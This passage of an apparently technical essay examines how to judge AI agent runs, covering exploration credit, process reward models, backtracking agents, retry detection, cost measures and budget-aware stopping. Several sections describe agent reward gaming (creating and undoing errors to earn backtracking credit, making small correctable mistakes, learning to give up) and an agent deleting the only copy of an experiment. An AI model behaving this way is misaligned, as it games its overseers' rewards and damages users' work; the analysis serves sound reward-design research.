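The version of the date test with five failing tests shows the second problem. To fix the last two, the agent must undo the change that made the other three pass, so the number of passing tests drops from three to zero. A reward for passing tests therefore penalises the only move that can lead to all five passing.

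This matters because agents seem to explore too little already. *Failing to Explore* (2026) compared language models with simple programs that search first and then use the best option they have found. The programs did better on every task and with every budget. In one task, the models had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, but they often settled near an early peak and spent most of their remaining queries around it. The paper analyzed these runs closely only for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so stronger models may not get stuck in the same way.

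### What a check is worth

Suppose a check costs $c$ steps, has a chance $p$ of changing the agent's plan, and saves $s$ steps if it does. On average it saves

$$p \cdot s - c$$

steps. In the date test, the check is to list the installed packages, which costs one step. At step 3 the agent has 38 steps left. If the version is wrong, it will waste all 38 without the check, but with the check it needs only two more steps to install the right version and rerun the test. So $s$ is 36. With the earlier one-in-twenty chance of a wrong version, the check saves 0.05 × 36 − 1 = 0.8 steps on average. Yet 19 times out of 20 it finds nothing, and a judge who looks only at the result will call it a wasted step.

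At step 9 the agent finds the time zone in the exported file, which makes a fault in the export module less likely. With some invented figures, the chances change like this:

| Cause | Chance before step 9 | Chance of finding the time zone in the file | Chance after step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong library version | 5% | 100% | 26% |
| Another fault in reading | 5% | 100% | 26% |
| Fault in the export module | 90% | 10% | 47% |

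The export module is still the most likely cause. But the check now saves about 6.6 steps (0.26 × 29 − 1), so it should come before any further edit. If a passing test is worth 100 steps, as in the earlier scoring of this example, the check is worth about 33 steps.

In the formula, $p$ is the chance that the result changes what the agent does. If the agent would go on editing the export module whatever the list showed, $p$ is zero and the check is a waste. The same is true if it lists the packages a second time when nothing has changed. So a judge can't give a fixed score to an action such as listing the packages.

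*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) offers a way to credit exploration before it improves an agent's results. The method calculates the best result an ideal agent could achieve using only what the real agent has found. The gap between that result and the best possible one is the regret due to poor exploration, and the rest of the agent's regret is due to poor use of what it knows. In a worked example, the total regret is 12, with 3 from exploration and 9 from exploitation. The exploration part had shrunk since the previous round although the total had grown, so the agent had explored usefully but then made poor use of what it found. The method assumes that someone can work out the ideal use of the findings, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

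### DataPRM

A pilot study in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* tested how existing process reward models handle trial and error. An agent running on Qwen3-235B answered questions from DABStep, a benchmark in which agents analyze data files by writing and running code. The researchers had each of three general-purpose process reward models pick one of the agent's attempts at each question, from up to 16. ThinkPRM raised accuracy from 32.67% for a single attempt to 40.00%, but none of the three beat majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no scorer.

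The models gave low scores to errors that the agent could easily correct. In one run, the agent assumed that a table had a column called "dataset", and an error message showed that the name was wrong. The researchers collected steps like this from runs that ended with the right answer, but the models often treated them as fatal.

They also missed *silent errors*, where the code runs without an error message but produces the wrong result. One agent reported that it had drawn a map with a 5.5 km risk zone around some proposed roads. Its program saved the map without the zone, but the model judging the run marked the step as correct. So the judging models gave too much weight to whether an error message appeared.

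The researchers then built their own process reward model, DataPRM, which has 4 billion parameters. It gives each step one of three scores:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | The step is sound and advances the solution directly |
| 0.5 | Correctable error | The step contains a small mistake, such as a wrong file path, and the response lets the agent correct it |
| 0 | Irrecoverable error | Faulty logic or an invented fact leads to a dead end |

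DataPRM can also run its own code in the agent's environment before giving a score, and it can query other models about documents and images. For the map, it could open the saved picture and look for the zone. The researchers trained it on more than 7,000 examples labelled by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose labels matched human experts' in 86 of 100 spot checks.

These are the success rates when each method chooses among 16 attempts:

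| Method of choosing | ScienceAgentBench | DABStep |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 20.51% | 29.11% |
| GenPRM (32 billion parameters) | 20.51% | 34.22% |
| Majority voting | 23.08% | 38.00% |
| The agent's own model as judge | 24.36% | 39.77% |
| DataPRM | 25.64% | 40.89% |

The paper's headline gains are larger, 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep, but they are gains over the agent on its own. Majority voting is a fairer comparison because, like DataPRM, it uses 16 attempts. The researchers used 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, so DataPRM's lead over voting there is two tasks.

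The two remedies each add about a percentage point on DABStep. A version of the scorer with neither reached 38.89%. Letting it run code raised this to 39.77%, and adding the middle score raised it to 40.89%. The version with neither already beat GenPRM by more than four points, so most of the advantage over the general models must come from something else, presumably training on data analysis.

The researchers also used DataPRM to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward came from the outcome and half from the mean of the step scores. The trained model reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two other sets of data questions, and outperformed a model trained on the outcome alone. The outcome-only model's choices became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, while the model trained with step scores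 made more varied choices and its reward kept rising. This fits the idea that gentler treatment of errors keeps a model exploring, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the middle score from that of the rest of DataPRM.

The middle score reduces the penalty for exploration but doesn't remove it. A successful ten-step run with four correctable errors gets a reward of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for a run without errors and 0.8 if those four steps scored zero. The 0.1 penalty is fair if the agent could have looked up the column names first, but less fair if guessing was the only way to learn them.

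In an appendix, the researchers justify the three scores as an equal mix of progress on the task and information about the environment. On that reading, listing the packages and finding the right version earns 0.5, while listing them again earns nothing. The score rightly favors the useful check, but it ignores how much a finding is worth, so a check that saves 29 steps earns the same as one that saves two.

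### Moves that no reasonable strategy would produce

DataPRM still relies on a model to judge each step. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates errors from the agent's actions alone. The agents moved around a grid and could see only which neighbouring cells were open. Some cells held tasks, and a task could require others to be complete first, so an agent often had to remember a place and return to it later. The tasks had random four-character names to keep the agent from guessing their order.

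At every move, the method lists the places worth going to, which are the unvisited cells the agent knows about and the tasks it has found and can now complete. If the final goal is ready, the list contains only that goal. A move is an error if it neither reaches a place on the list nor brings the agent closer to one. It counts as an exploration error if the list contains only unvisited cells, an exploitation error if it contains only tasks, and both if it contains both.

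This rule alone has a loophole. If there are places worth going to on both sides, every move brings the agent closer to one of them, so it could walk back and forth forever. Park and colleagues therefore keep a second count, which starts again whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a task:

$$S = c + e + n$$

Here $c$ is the number of loops the agent has closed, $e$ counts each use of a passage beyond the second, and $n$ counts each visit to a cell beyond the second. When several places are on the list, a move that raises $S$ is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. Suppose the agent starts at A in a row of three cells it already knows, A, B and C:

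| Moves | $e$ | $n$ | $S$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, then B to C | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| C to B, then B to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A to B again | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| B to C again | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Looking into a branch and coming back once is free, but going into it again is not.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Models with fewer exploration errors succeeded far more often. The logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation errors accounted for 0.6%. Some of this link comes from the test's design, because an agent can't complete a goal it hasn't found. A failing agent also keeps moving until its budget runs out, which gives it more chances to wander.

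Experiments that changed one thing at a time are more informative. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63% of runs with the basic prompt, 80% when told to prioritise unvisited cells and 50% when told to prioritise tasks it had already found. In another experiment, the harness gave the model a running summary of where it had been, which cells were left and which tasks were ready. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. The summary contained nothing the model had not already seen, so some of what looks like a poor search strategy is a failure to keep track of that information.

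Other measures compare the agent's actions with one correct path, so they penalise an agent that takes a different good route, and can reward one for imitating the expected sequence of tool calls. Park and colleagues' method has no preferred route. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of a run Opus tended to head straight for known tasks, while Gemini kept looking at new cells on the way. The method is also hard to game with superficial variety, because revisiting old cells in a new order still raises the count.

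The method would be easier to fool outside a grid. Every edit to a program creates a state that is new to the agent, so the agent with the date test would appear to enter a new cell each time it changed the export module. To use the method on coding runs, a judge would have to define a place by what the agent has learned or ruled out, which again requires judgement. Even on the grid, visiting a new cell, however unpromising, never counts as an error unless the goal is ready.

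### TreeFlex

Most agents have no separate action for turning back. They have to undo their changes by hand, and the record of the failed attempt stays in the context they work from. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, built an agent that can return to a saved state with one command. A single model takes two roles in turn:

1. As navigator, it sees a short summary of every saved state. It chooses one and writes an instruction for what to do there.
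2. The harness restores that state. In a coding task, this includes the files as they were at the time.
3. As worker, the model carries out the instruction. It sees only the history that led to the chosen state, without the failed attempts on other branches.
4. The worker either saves a new state with a summary or proposes a solution.
5. The navigator approves the proposal or chooses a state to continue from.

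In one run, the agent had to name a song from clues about its video and its composer. It proposed the right song at once but had no evidence for the video's date. It then found press releases from December 2015 and wrongly thought they conflicted with the question. The navigator went back to the start to look for a rival song, found none, and returned to the state with the press releases. The worker then noticed that 2015 was within the range the question allowed. The failed search gave the agent a reason to recheck the date, though a step-by-step scorer might count that search as wasted effort.

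The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. In successful runs, the trainer also penalises failed tool calls and, in research tasks, searches unrelated to the instruction. The reward doesn't depend on how often the agent branches or turns back.

Li and colleagues compared TreeFlex with ReAct, which keeps everything in one history, and with FoldAgent, which can hand subtasks to temporary branches but cannot restore an earlier state. On 150 research questions, a trained 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.8% correctly with TreeFlex, 41.5% with ReAct and 42.8% with FoldAgent. On 500 software tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 54.9% with TreeFlex and 43.3% with FoldAgent. With a prompt that encouraged delegation, the FoldAgent figure was 45.2%.

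TreeFlex also made many more searches and document reads per research question, 30.4 compared with 5.4 for ReAct. Extra attempts don't close the accuracy gap, since voting over five ReAct attempts used 27.0 calls and reached only 44.0%. The software result is less clear. Before training, FoldAgent with the delegating prompt solved 49.5% of the tasks, close to TreeFlex's 51.1%. Training made FoldAgent worse. Trained TreeFlex is 5.4 points ahead of the untrained FoldAgent, but it took 29.3 minutes per task compared with 21.9.

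More turning back did not mean better results. On the software tasks, the share of runs in which TreeFlex returned to an earlier state fell during training while its success rate rose:

| TreeFlex on software tasks | Runs that returned to an earlier state | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.0% | 51.1% |
| Trained, every word weighted equally | 24.7% | 52.1% |
| Trained, every run weighted equally | 12.2% | 54.9% |

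The trained agent may have made better first attempts and so had less to undo. In the research tasks, seven versions of the training produced agents that branched at very different rates, but their accuracy stayed between 44.2% and 48.8%. Each version was trained only once, so small differences mean little. Still, rewarding backtracking on the software tasks would have favored the untrained model, which backtracked most.

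### Telling a new approach from a retry

A judge who wants to credit a change of approach can start by counting different actions. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found that repeated actions were associated with failure in coding agents, while actions that departed from the previous one were more common in successful runs. But an agent can vary its actions without changing its approach. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a small model that made the same failing call six times. When the harness banned exact repeats, the model sent the same call with pieces of the error message attached. This example comes from the worst task in the set and was chosen as an illustration.

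A better test is whether the new action still depends on the assumption that failed. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) uses this definition, so a superficial variant that keeps the assumption counts as a retry. Applied to the date test, it gives these results:

| New action | Still assumes a fault in the export module? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the notation of the time zone | Yes | Retry |
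| Rewrites the module from scratch | Yes | Retry, though a large one |
| Reads a hand-written file with the date library | No | New approach |
| Lists the installed packages | No | New approach |

The size of a change is therefore a poor guide, and so is the agent's description of it, since the agent can announce a completely different approach and then edit the same module. Similarly, under the instructions for a model judge in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), small changes of argument or target don't count as a correction.

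*When Successful Strategies Fail* also measured how often agents retried after something in their environment had changed. GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8% of runs, GPT-5.4-mini in 15.2% and Kimi-2.6 in 18.1%. One retry led straight to another 9% of the time for GPT-5.5, 50% for GPT-5.4-mini and 6% for Kimi-2.6. Kimi-2.6 retried in the most runs but usually stopped after one attempt, which adds little work, while GPT-5.4-mini was more likely to get stuck retrying.

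The same paper credits an agent with revising its strategy only if the new strategy overcomes the obstacle. This criterion is too strict for judging decisions, because a sensible new strategy can also fail.

Automatic rules can catch some retries. *AgentRewind* (2026) records which requirement each attempt fails first and stops the run when five attempts in a row fail at the same one. This rule ignores cosmetic differences between attempts, but it can also stop an agent that is ruling out one cause after another while the same test keeps failing. *PIVOT* (2026) intervenes earlier, with a prompt that requires the agent to explain a failed tool call and name a completely different approach before trying again. A judge can then compare the approach the agent named with what it did next.

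### How an agent can game a reward for backtracking

In most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent had recovered from an error. But if a trainer rewards recovery itself, an agent can create errors in order to recover from them. Suppose the agent with the date test earns 1 for the repair, loses 0.01 per step and gains 0.05 each time it undoes a change. The direct repair takes three steps and earns 0.97. If the agent first makes and undoes 18 pointless edits, it takes 39 steps and earns 1.51.

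Giving correctable errors a middle score carries a milder form of this risk. If each one earns 0.5, an agent that can't make progress does better by making small, correctable mistakes than by attempting something difficult that might score zero. A judge who mistakes persistence for diligence may even reward futile retries.

Rewarding only the outcome, as TreeFlex mostly does, removes the incentive. Rewarding changes in an estimate of how promising the situation looks also removes it, because the changes from an edit and its reversal cancel out. A useful probe raises the estimate because the agent knows more afterwards, but repeating the probe doesn't raise it again.

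If the estimate was too high, it will still fall when a probe reveals a dead end, and the agent will lose reward for the discovery. The loss cancels the credit that earlier steps received for going the wrong way, so the total for the run is right. But a judge who reads the scores one at a time will blame the step that found the dead end instead of the steps that led into it.

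## Judging what the agent spent and when it should have stopped

Learning that an approach won't work is useful, but an agent can spend too much on learning it. Steps, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), money and time are all limited, and every plan divides them up, even if the agent never mentions a budget. The agent with the failing date test, for example, spent nearly all of its budget on its first guess.

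### Measuring cost

Four measures cover most of what a judge needs:

- *Cost per run* is the total spent divided by the number of runs.
- *Cost per success* is the total spent, including on failed runs, divided by the number of successes.
- *Effort on parts that succeeded* is the average number of steps on each subgoal the agent completed. It measures how directly the agent works.
- *Effort on parts that failed* is the average number of steps on each subgoal it did not complete. It measures how long the agent persists.

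Spending per task and spending per solved task can rank agents in opposite orders. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of software security tasks, open-weight models averaged 7.2 million tokens per task and the frontier models averaged 20.9 million. But the open-weight models solved under 4% of the tasks, and one of them, GLM-5, cost more than $450 per solved task in one part of the benchmark.

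Looking only at resource use per step can hide an agent's failures. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) forced some of an agent's attempts to time out, so that it had to start again. In one set-up, one forced failure raised the energy used per goal to 1.6–2.0 times its normal level, and two raised it to 2.6–2.9 times, while the energy per model call stayed within 15% of normal.

How much a run seems to have spent also depends on whether it is measured in time, tokens or money. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs took 4.07 times as long as successful ones but cost only 1.27 times as much. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for bugs in interactive software, Grok 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 59.0% and 57.5% of the tasks, but Grok took 12 minutes per task and Qwen took 102. Using fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a lower bill. *The AI Era's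 Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns rereading the removed content.

### Do expensive runs do better?

Failed runs usually cost more than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. The paper reports the two costs separately because an average across both would describe neither. Separate figures help someone diagnose an agent, but someone paying for many tasks still needs the cost per success.

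Hard tasks both cost more and fail more often, which could explain part of the difference. To control for this, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software tasks and compared the four runs. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while repeated views and edits of the same file rose sharply in the expensive runs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) made a similar comparison on much longer tasks, with a median of 7.6 million tokens per run. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens for their task passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most.

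An agent stops once it has found a solution and otherwise carries on, so failure also causes spending. A smaller budget therefore wouldn't necessarily have improved the runs that spent the most. High spending is better treated as a reason to look at the run.

How many tokens an agent uses on tasks it can't solve depends on the model. Bai and colleagues found 230 tasks that all eight models solved and 100 that none did. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens per task on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more.

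### Steps per subgoal in OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much effort an agent spends on each part of a task. The benchmark has 305 tasks in which an agent operates a computer from screenshots, for example to prepare a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation. Each task has about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order, and some subgoals are impossible, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. A language model labels each step with the subgoal it was for and judges whether the agent completed that subgoal. The researchers checked the model's output against human annotators.

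| Model | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal | Tasks with all feasible subgoals completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 75.7% | $3.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 | 76.7% | $4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 76.4% | $2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 74.8% | $9.56 |
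| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.6 | 10.7 | 26.8 | 74.4% | $0.51 |
| Minimax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 | 28.9% | $1.04 |

The first five models succeed about equally often but behave very differently when they can't make progress. Sonnet 5 takes about four times as many steps as Opus 5 on infeasible subgoals, but it is still cheaper because each of its steps costs less. Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives $3.23 per success for Sonnet 5, $4.44 for Opus 5, $12.78 for Sol and $0.69 for Luna.

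Giving up quickly on infeasible subgoals is good only if the agent also completes the feasible ones. Qwen 3.6 27B spends just 12.5 steps on an infeasible subgoal, but it completes only 29.0% of the feasible ones. Opus 5 completes 85.6% of them and Sonnet 5 completes 89.2%, so Opus 5 may sometimes give up too soon. The figures for infeasible subgoals may be the least reliable, since the judging model is much worse than people at recognising that a subgoal is infeasible.

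Averages can hide waste in a successful run. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck several times, once for 59 steps of actions unrelated to its goal.

### When to stop retrying

An agent often can't tell in advance whether an approach is feasible, but each failure is evidence. Suppose that an approach either never works or works with a chance of 0.6 per try, and that both possibilities are equally likely at first. A try costs 1 and success is worth 10. After $n$ failures, the chance that the approach can work at all is

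$$q_n = \frac{0.4^n}{1 + 0.4^n}$$

The next try succeeds with a chance of $0.6\,q_n$, so its expected gain, before subtracting the cost, is $6\,q_n$:

| Failures so far | Chance that the approach can work | Expected gain of the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.36 |

After two failures, the next try costs more than its expected gain, and later tries are worth even less, so the agent should stop. An agent that follows this rule earns 2.5 on average after costs, while one that allows itself ten tries loses 0.83, although it succeeds slightly more often.

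Each further retry can still look reasonable. If the agent dismisses every failure as a detail, it keeps valuing the next try at 3.0, and a judge who sees only the latest try will do the same. To judge the retry, they need to know how many similar tries have failed. The resources those tries used don't matter, because the agent can't get them back.

The answer changes if the agent has a second approach with the same odds as the first had at the start. It should then switch after a single failure, because a fresh try is worth 3.0 and a retry 1.7. If the second approach also fails once, going back to the first is as good as continuing with the second.

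Retries on real tasks lose value in much the same way. *FC-SWE* (2026) gave an agent up to 11 attempts at each of 500 software tasks, stopping when a test confirmed a solution. The untrained model solved 27.9% of tasks with one attempt and 61.1% with eleven. The second attempt solved 11.7% of the tasks left over from the first, but the eleventh solved only about 1.5% of those still remaining. Going by the token counts, the first attempt used about 8.5 million tokens per solved task, and the eleventh used roughly 160 million for each task it added. The success rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the eleventh attempt is worthwhile, because that also depends on how much a solution is worth.

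An agent can also spend more on each attempt by reasoning longer. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested this on 25 hard software tasks. All six timeouts and all four empty solutions occurred at the higher effort settings. The paper also simulated a rule that starts at low effort and raises it when there is evidence of trouble. The rule raised the effort on about two thirds of the tasks and did not improve the trade-off between cost and success.

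### Agents that know their budget

An agent that isn't told its budget may also stop too soon. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a fixed allowance of web searches and page visits. When they raised the allowance from 30 of each to 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. The model stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck.

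The researchers then added a note after every tool result showing how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. With an allowance of 100 calls, the note raised Gemini's accuracy on a set of hard web questions from 12.6% to 14.6%. With the note and an allowance of only 10, Gemini reached 12.8%, about the same as without the note at 100, and cost 31% less. At an allowance of 100, the note improved accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by a modest 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

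A fuller version of the method, BATS, checks each proposed answer against the question's requirements. It continues if the line of search looks promising and the budget allows, and changes direction if it finds a contradiction or has too little budget left to go deeper. It reached 24.6%, but it kept making new attempts until the budget ran out, so part of the gain came from using more of the budget. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, it reached 18.7%.

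Agents are poor at estimating what they still need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs without a budget limit, then went back through each turn and asked the same model to estimate the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. All five models tended to guess too low. In failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

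Their warnings were still useful. Stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 would have saved the most tokens but gave the most false alarms.

Small models may need training before they can use budget information. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters write code to operate simulated apps, and told them their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. After training with rewards that depended on the budget, agents made about 1.9 calls to the apps per step when they had 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32.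 An agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget.

A judge can test whether an agent uses information about its budget by running the same task with different budgets. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) does this on tasks where every action has a price, and checks whether the agent chooses different tools as the budget changes.

Developers already offer both advisory and enforced budgets. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running token countdown that helps the model prioritize and finish its work in an orderly way. Avilla's *Budgets* (2026) describes an enforced spending cap that pauses the session when the agent reaches it. A cap limits how much an agent can spend on a bad plan, but it doesn't improve the plan.

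### Stopping a run from outside

A separate monitor can also end runs that look likely to fail. Suppose it avoids a share $g$ of the original cost, its own checks cost a share $m$, and it stops a share $r$ of the runs that would have succeeded. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, show that the cost per success then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - g + m}{1 - r}$$

so it falls only if $g$ is greater than $m + r$.

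Their monitor combines five small models, each with 7 billion parameters. At step 5 and every third step after that, the models read the agent's last three steps and estimate the chance of failure. The agent's runs on 425 software tasks cost $28.44. Monitoring them with the small models cost $0.44, while a large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have cost $33.20, more than the runs. The small models lowered the cost per success by 4.5% and preserved 99.0% of the successful runs, but they caught only 5.0% of the failures.

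By these figures, the monitor saved about $1.55 and lost three solutions. That trade is worthwhile only if a solution is worth less than about 50 cents, or if someone can cheaply rerun the stopped tasks. On a harder set of tasks, the same monitor cut the cost per success by 24.2% but stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. An agent can therefore look more efficient on cost per success while getting much less done, so a judge should also report the number of successes.

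### Why a flat penalty on length goes wrong

Trainers can discourage waste by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each step the agent takes. In theory, this works if the penalty matches the resources a step uses, because a useful check then saves enough later steps to offset its own penalty. In practice, the penalty can easily discourage checks.

Suppose eight runs of a task all succeed. Seven take 10 steps, and one takes 11 because the agent also lists the installed packages and finds nothing wrong. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the careful run gets a reward of 0.89 and the others get 0.90. Many training methods, including the one in *ScalePRM*, divide differences in reward by their spread, so the careful run scores −2.65, the same score it would get if it were the only one of the eight to fail. The check may be worth the extra step over many tasks, but in most groups the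 agent is punished severely for it. Some checks also prevent damage that the reward doesn't measure. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment would have needed extra steps to look inside the directory first.

An agent trained with the penalty can also learn to give up. Suppose success earns 1 and each step loses 0.01. If a hard task takes 40 steps and succeeds 30% of the time, attempting it earns 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 on average, while stopping immediately earns about zero. Stopping is right if a success is worth only 100 steps, but if it is worth 1,000, the penalty is ten times too high.

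Several training methods soften the penalty:

- *WebSeer* (2025) charges nothing up to a set output length and then increases the penalty gradually. It also reduces the reward each time the agent submits another answer.
- *Bench2Robust* (2026) takes 0.02 off the reward of a completed task for each step after the twelfth, but never lets this discount cut the reward below 0.3. An unfinished task earns at most 0.3. Finishing slowly therefore never earns less than giving up, unless the agent repeats identical calls, which brings a separate penalty. Beyond 47 steps, however, further waste costs nothing.
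- The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty of 0.1 for stopping before a minimum number of tool calls. A run that times out earns zero, with no further penalty.

Lamb and colleagues compared different penalties directly. For each budget, they measured how often each trained agent succeeded within it. The table gives the average gap to the best method at each budget, over eight experiments:

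| Reward rule | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Penalty for overspending that depends on how often and how far the agent does it | 2.92 |
| Zero for any run that exceeds the budget | 3.33 |
| Steady charge from the first action | 3.75 |
| −1 for any run that exceeds the budget, even a successful one | 6.00 |
| Training runs cut off at the budget | 7.56 |
| Penalty that starts at zero at the limit and grows with the overspend | 14.01 |

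The −1 rule generally kept agents within their budgets most reliably, but it ranks a failure within the budget above a success just outside it. Cutting runs off at the limit did worse than letting them finish for no reward, perhaps because an agent that is cut off never learns from what happens after the limit. The steady charge did fairly well, so a flat penalty isn't always harmful. Two choices may have helped: the charge was a share of the stated budget, and the training method did not divide rewards by their spread.

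*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising a specific action that a program can verify, rather than a lack of progress, and giving credit for the acceptable alternative. In its experiments, such a penalty cut destructive actions to a sixth of their level under outcome-only training, and the agent issued more productive commands. By the same principle, a penalty for waste would apply to listing the packages twice when nothing has changed, but not to a long search that keeps ruling out causes.

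## Comparing the run with another way of doing the task

To call a run wasteful or its plan poor, a judge needs some idea of what a better run would look like. The record of a single run seldom provides one, because it shows only what the agent did. In the example of the failing date test, none of the 40 steps mentions the installed packages. A judge who has had trouble with library versions before will think of the packages, but another will see the run as patient work on a difficult bug.

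Model judges that score runs one at a time have the same difficulty. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows in several languages, the judge's average scores for the leading agents all fell between 0.73 and 0.84 and did not follow the agents' actual grades. Claude Opus 4.8 in one harness had a much higher grade than Opus 4.7 in another, 0.923 compared with 0.709, but the judge gave them nearly the same score, 0.828 and 0.831. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), 139 of 180 separately scored candidates received between 0.45 and 0.55.

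A judge can get the missing alternative in four ways:

| Comparison | What it needs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Match the run against a reference plan | A known good plan | Marks down other good plans |
| Compare its cost with that of an efficient solution | A successful run and a fair reference | Can't tell waste from useful checks |
| Branch from one state and compare the results | A state that the judge can restore | Every branch inherits earlier commitments |
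| Compare whole runs of the same task | Several runs and a capable judge | The judge rewards visible effort |

### Matching a reference plan

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a small model to write a complete plan, including the tool for each step, before a second model carried it out. The reward compares the plan with a reference plan of $m$ steps, position by position:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,\,m)} \mathbb{1}[\tau_i = \tau_i^*]$$

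Here $n$ is the number of steps in the agent's plan, $\tau_i$ is the tool planned for step $i$ and $\tau_i^*$ is the tool at the same position in the reference. The term in the sum is 1 if the two tools match and 0 if they don't. A plan with the same tools as the reference, in the same order, scores 1, and steps past the end of the reference add nothing to the sum.

This worked well on ToolHop, a set of questions that take about four tool calls each. The system answered 56.5% correctly, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. When the researchers rewarded the planner only for correct final answers, the system answered 23.4% correctly. Position-by-position matching gives the planner partial credit even when the answer is wrong, which helps a weak model learn. ToolHop questions probably also allow few sensible orders of tools, so a good plan rarely differs from the reference.

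The date test allows several. Suppose the reference plan is to list the packages, read the requirements file, install a package and run the test. Each step is then worth 0.25:

| Plan | Repairs the fault? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| List packages, read file, install package, run test | Yes | 1 |
| Read file, list packages, install package, run test | Yes | 0.5 |
| Run test, list packages, read file, install package, run test | Yes | 0 |
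| List packages, read file, edit file, run test | No | 0.75 |

The plan that begins by reproducing the fault gets a reward of 0, because this sensible first step shifts every other step back by one position. The plan that edits the export module gets a higher reward than two of the three plans that work. The reward also doesn't depend on what each step is for, so a plan to install the wrong version would still get a reward of 1.

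Looser matching fixes the problem with order but can reward unnecessary tool calls. *ParaAgent* (2026) rewards an agent for using the tools in a reference set. An agent that called every available tool would get full marks on this measure alone, so the method also judges the answer separately. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), a model judge receives the reference run with a note that it is not the only valid solution. This is fairer to other plans, but the judge must work out for itself whether a different plan is equally good.

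### Measuring cost against an efficient solution

A judge can also disregard which route the agent took and compare only its length with that of a reference solution. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) provides a short reference solution for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Two graduate students took the steps from the task's source where there was one, such as an answer in an online forum, and otherwise worked them out themselves. They checked each other's work, then carried out every solution on the benchmark's own system to confirm that it passed. The solutions average about 3 actions for tasks in an image editor and 13 for tasks in a spreadsheet.

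An agent's efficiency score over $n$ tasks is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} r_t \cdot \frac{\text{human steps}_t}{\text{agent steps}_t}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

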